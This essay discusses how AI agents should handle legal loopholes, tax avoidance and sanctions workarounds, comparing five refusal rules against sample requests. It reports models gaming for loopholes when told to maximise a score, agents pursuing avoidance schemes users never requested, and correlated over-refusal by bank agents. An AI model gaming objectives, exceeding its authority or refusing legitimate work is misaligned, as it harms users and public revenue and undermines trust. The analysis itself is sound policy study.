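An agent could interpret the law by predicting how a court would rule, as American federal judges do when they have to apply state law that the state's highest court has not settled. If the agent relied on its own reading instead, it might act on an eccentric conclusion, and outsiders would struggle to tell a fair reading from a rationalisation.

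When predicting how a court would rule, the agent would have to leave out improper influences. It could not treat an act as lawful just because it could hide the evidence or because the judge takes bribes. Prediction also gives little guidance on rules that no court is likely to consider, including some limits on the US executive branch.

### The letter and the purpose

More than 40 scholars discussed the proposal in Cambridge in August 2025. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, one question was whether an agent should follow a statute's wording (textualism) or read it in light of its aim (purposivism). The workshop did not settle this, but a developer still has to choose, and the software will then apply that choice automatically on a huge scale.

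The workshop also considered the dangers of perfect enforcement. Legislators write some rules expecting officials to enforce them only part of the time. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that never breaks the speed limit, even in a medical emergency.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) thinks that an AI agent might respect the spirit of the law if it took what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "internal point of view". People who take this view accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct and do not merely predict the penalty for breaking it. Kolt contrasts such an agent with one that Schneier imagined in 2021, which is told to make the "maximum profit legally". Schneier expected that agent to find loopholes that people would never notice. Kolt accepts that researchers may not be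 able to build Hart's attitude into a model, or to distinguish it from good behaviour during a test.

People who accept the law as binding can still disagree about what it requires. The judges in the Duke of Westminster's case all accepted it, but they disagreed about whether to look past the legal form of his deeds. Kolt and colleagues treat textualism and purposivism as options a designer must choose between. They also concede that an AI system's use of loopholes might not differ much from what lawyers routinely do for clients.

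### What developers' published rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, requires them to comply with applicable laws. *Law-Following AI* quotes an earlier version that barred "producing content that's illegal or directly taking illegal actions". Avoidance that a court would uphold is not illegal, so this rule gives a model no reason to refuse it.

Anthropic's original constitution told its Claude models to prefer responses least associated with "illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". As Kolt points out, the January 2026 version does not list breaking the law among its absolute prohibitions. Anthropic instead asks Claude to weigh a request's likely harms against its benefits, with the rule of law as one consideration. Claude may therefore refuse a lawful request that would do serious harm, but the constitution sets no specific rule for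 tax avoidance or similar schemes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that every model's constitution could in principle be required to begin with the same section, which would take precedence over the rest. Kolt suggests that this section could be about obeying the law. It would still have to specify what the model should do with a scheme that follows the letter of the law but not its spirit.

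### Five candidate rules

The following rules would give an agent a more definite answer.

1. **Clear illegality.** The agent refuses only what is clearly illegal. This version is constructed for comparison.
2. **Prediction.** The agent refuses what a court would probably hold illegal. *Law-Following AI* discusses this approach as an appealing option but does not commit to it.
3. **Purpose.** The agent refuses anything that defeats a law's purpose. Kolt and colleagues want agents to respect the spirit of the law, but this flat duty to refuse goes further than they do.
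4. **Disclosure.** The agent acts only on positions that the user would disclose to the relevant authority. This rule is constructed from the disclosure duties in tax law.
5. **Field by field.** The agent applies whatever line each field of law draws. It might help with openly declared tax avoidance that has a sound legal basis, but refuse a workaround that sanctions law forbids. This rule is also constructed, though it follows naturally from telling an agent to obey existing law.

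### American tax advice as a model for prediction

The prediction rule needs a threshold. American tax law has several, which determine when taxpayers and their advisers risk penalties for a position that turns out to be wrong.

| Standard | Usual estimate of the chance of success | What it generally permits |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | About 20% | The taxpayer can take the position without a penalty if she discloses it. |
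| Substantial authority | About 40% | She can take it without a special disclosure. |
| More likely than not | More than 50% | An adviser can prepare a return that relies on a tax shelter. |

Only the last figure comes from the official rules, and the other two are conventions among tax practitioners. Stricter rules apply to some shelters, and disclosure does not remove the penalty for a transaction without economic substance.

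Suppose an agent estimates that an ordinary business deduction has a 30% chance of surviving in court. Under the simple prediction rule, it would have to refuse, because the claim would probably fail. Under the American standards, it could claim the deduction and explain the doubt on the return. At 45%, it could claim the deduction without the explanation. The consultant in the earlier example gave her claim a 10% chance, which is too low for any of the three standards, however unlikely an audit is.

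A developer could decide how sure an agent must be that an action is lawful based on what happens if the agent is wrong. If a deduction turns out to be mistaken, the taxpayer can pay the tax owed with interest, so 40% might be enough to claim it. An agent shipping equipment that could help make missiles might need to be 95% sure that the export is lawful.

These thresholds are useful only if the agent's estimates are good. In the Shelter Check tests, models that have since been superseded approved many tax strategies that experts had deliberately broken. Users can also shop for a favourable opinion, at almost no cost, by asking repeatedly. If a weak claim has a one-in-ten chance of clearing the threshold on each independent attempt, a user who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one favourable answer. The agent could keep a record of its earlier answers, but the user could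 open a new account or try a different model.

### The same five requests under each rule

Suppose an agent receives these requests today:

- The self-employed surveyor wants to pay £20,000 into her pension and claim the tax relief.
- A British company wants to pay a director £100,000 as a "loan" from an offshore trust and deduct no tax. Nobody expects him to repay it.
- A dealmaker wants to cut Orlov's stake in Delta Shipping from 50% to 49% through a genuine sale, so that American banks can deal with the company. Neither the dealmaker nor the agent's provider is American, and the sale takes place wholly outside the United States.
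- A British courier firm wants a contract that calls its couriers self-employed and lets them send substitutes. The firm controls their hours and pay, and would not really accept a substitute.
- A shop owner wants an invoice for repairs that never took place.

| Request | Clear illegality | Prediction | Purpose | Disclosure | Field by field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension | Act | Act | Act | Act | Act |
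| Loan | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Act if the company would report every fact | Refuse |
| 49% stake | Act | Uncertain | Refuse | Act if the dealmaker would show OFAC the whole plan | Refuse unless OFAC approves |
| Contractor label | Probably act | Refuse | Refuse | Act if the firm would describe the real working arrangements | Refuse |
| False invoice | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

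The rules give the same answer for the pension and the false invoice, so those requests cannot help a developer choose between the rules. The answers differ most for the 49% stake. It is hard to predict how a court would rule on the stake, because OFAC's guidance gives effect to a genuine sale, while Order 14024 seems to forbid a sale made to avoid sanctions. The contractor label is harder to decide under the first rule, because a person's status depends on how the work is done, and the agent may know only what the firm tells it.

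### Objections and replies

An agent that refused only clearly illegal requests could still design avoidance schemes for a promoter. A new scheme is rarely clearly illegal, since no court has considered it, and the agent could produce another version each time one failed in court. However, people often need help when the law is genuinely unclear. If the surveyor asks whether she can deduct part of her rent because she works at home, an agent that refused every doubtful question would leave her to pay a specialist. This is a good reason to refuse only clearly illegal requests in everyday tax matters, but a much weaker one for exports, because a later judgment cannot bring the goods back.

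Predictions of how courts will rule can fail when judges change direction, so prediction is safer when the agent has to report its doubts as well as its conclusion. In 2005 an agent might have relied on *Dextra* and approved loan schemes like the one that later failed in the Rangers case, as human advisers did. But it could have explained the risk on each return and told users about the government's 2004 warning. Users could then have declined the scheme or set money aside.

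The purpose rule is most dangerous when the law's purpose is bad. Suppose a government bans newspapers from criticising the president, and a journalist publishes her criticism as a podcast because the law mentions only print. The podcast defeats the purpose of the ban, so the agent would refuse to help her. *Law-Following AI* warns that law-following agents could become tools of repression in an autocracy, and a duty to serve the law's purpose would increase that risk. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers might turn to international human rights law when domestic law violates those rights. That could protect the journalist, but a developer would then have to decide which national laws its agents should disregard.

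People can disagree about the purpose of even a legitimate law, as they did in the case the Revenue lost to Professor Willoughby. A narrower rule, based on Britain's double reasonableness test, could have the agent refuse a plan only if nobody could reasonably defend it. The agent would then probably refuse the surveyor's circular loans but accept Alder's warehouse deal with the logistics firm.

A harmful plan can still do harm after it is disclosed. Nvidia announced its A800 chip openly, and a company could tell the tax authority every detail of a scheme that costs the public millions. The agent also has only the user's word for what she would disclose. A developer can solve this second problem by requiring actual disclosure. For a tax return, the agent could attach an explanation and refuse to file without it. This requirement would still permit some harmful avoidance, but officials could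 see it and respond. The requirement works less well for the courier firm, which does not normally send its contracts to an authority.

The field-by-field rule reproduces the law's gaps, so an agent following it would have helped Mr Mayes, whose artificial scheme worked. The agent must also decide whose law applies, which is difficult if the user, the bank and the agent's servers are in different countries. The best argument for the rule is that Parliament can close a gap after public debate, whereas a private company that refuses lawful tax claims imposes its own tax policy on its users. Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a "lower bound", so a developer could still add other limits and publish them.

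Of the five, the field-by-field rule gives the most defensible answers in the table, because it accounts for the harm each field of law is meant to prevent. It also requires the most legal knowledge. Adding an actual disclosure requirement would be useful in tax, where the agent may misread the law and officials can correct the mistake later.

### Explaining, designing and carrying out a scheme

If an agency nurse asks why her payslip describes part of her wages as a loan, the agent should explain fully how such schemes work and tell her that she may owe the tax. A student or journalist has equally good reasons to ask. In the United States, a legal ban on explaining unlawful schemes might also conflict with the First Amendment, a question that *Law-Following AI* leaves open.

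Designing a scheme means fitting the steps to a particular user's facts. An agent that does this resembles a promoter, and Britain penalises people who design abusive schemes for a fee. Carrying out the scheme involves the agent more directly, because it sends the money or files the false statement itself. Anthropic's 2026 constitution treats a model as more responsible for harm it causes directly than for harm someone else causes with its help. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who taught a class that a burglar attended.

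This is a sensible starting point, but the person who designs a scheme can do much more damage than the one who carries it out. Filing the surveyor's return puts £27,000 at risk, compared with £5.4 million for designing the scheme for a promoter who sells it to 200 people. A developer should therefore not relax its rules on designing schemes just because a human will file the returns.

Users can also divide the work among several agents. The dealmaker might ask one agent about ownership thresholds, have another draft the share sale and use a third to transfer the shares. Each request looks ordinary on its own, but an unusual figure can still prompt an agent to ask about the purpose. According to *Can we rely on law*, companies responded to a 50% ownership test in American export controls by using shells that were 49.9% owned. Officials then treated a significant minority stake as a warning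 sign.

An agent may pursue tax avoidance that the user never asked for. A user who says "cut my tax bill" may be thinking of pension contributions, while the agent finds a scheme of circular loans. In the SocioHack study, models looked for loopholes when told only to get the highest score. Kolt and colleagues suggest that agents follow the principles of agency law, which include staying within their authority and asking for clarification. The agent should therefore get the user's explicit agreement before it goes beyond ordinary planning, especially since the user will owe any tax and penalties if the scheme fails.

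### When many agents use one loophole

Suppose a tax agent finds a loophole that saves a self-employed person £2,000 and offers it to 300,000 users. The state loses £600 million in one year. HMRC estimated all avoidance in 2023–24 at £700 million.

A human adviser may see only a few clients who can use a particular gap. Kolt expects many agents to run on a small number of models, so their actions may be highly correlated. He also warns that individually harmless decisions can be destructive together. If the tax agent has misread the law, all 300,000 users will owe the money back. HMRC has spent years trying to collect the loan charge from about 45,000 people.

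When many people use the same loophole, a single test case can settle the law for all of them. *Can we rely on law* describes a harder problem, in which AI agents give many people different workarounds and a court has to consider each on its merits. People can keep using their workarounds in the meantime. The post suggests creating specialised bodies to handle the volume of cases.

A developer should judge such a loophole by its total effect, since its agent will in practice give the same answer to everyone in the same position. But it would be arbitrary to help the first 1,000 people and refuse the next. It would be fairer for the developer to tell the tax authority about the loophole as soon as the agent starts recommending it, without naming any users. Existing disclosure duties may not require this, because the developer of a general-purpose agent may not count as a promoter. Legislators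 could extend those duties, but they would need to limit the report to the method so that people could still ask an agent for confidential advice.

Excessive caution spreads in the same way. If one bank refuses a company because a sanctioned shareholder owns 25% of it, the company can try another. But if every bank used agents built on the same model, and that model treated any such stake as circumvention, the company might not find a bank that would accept it.
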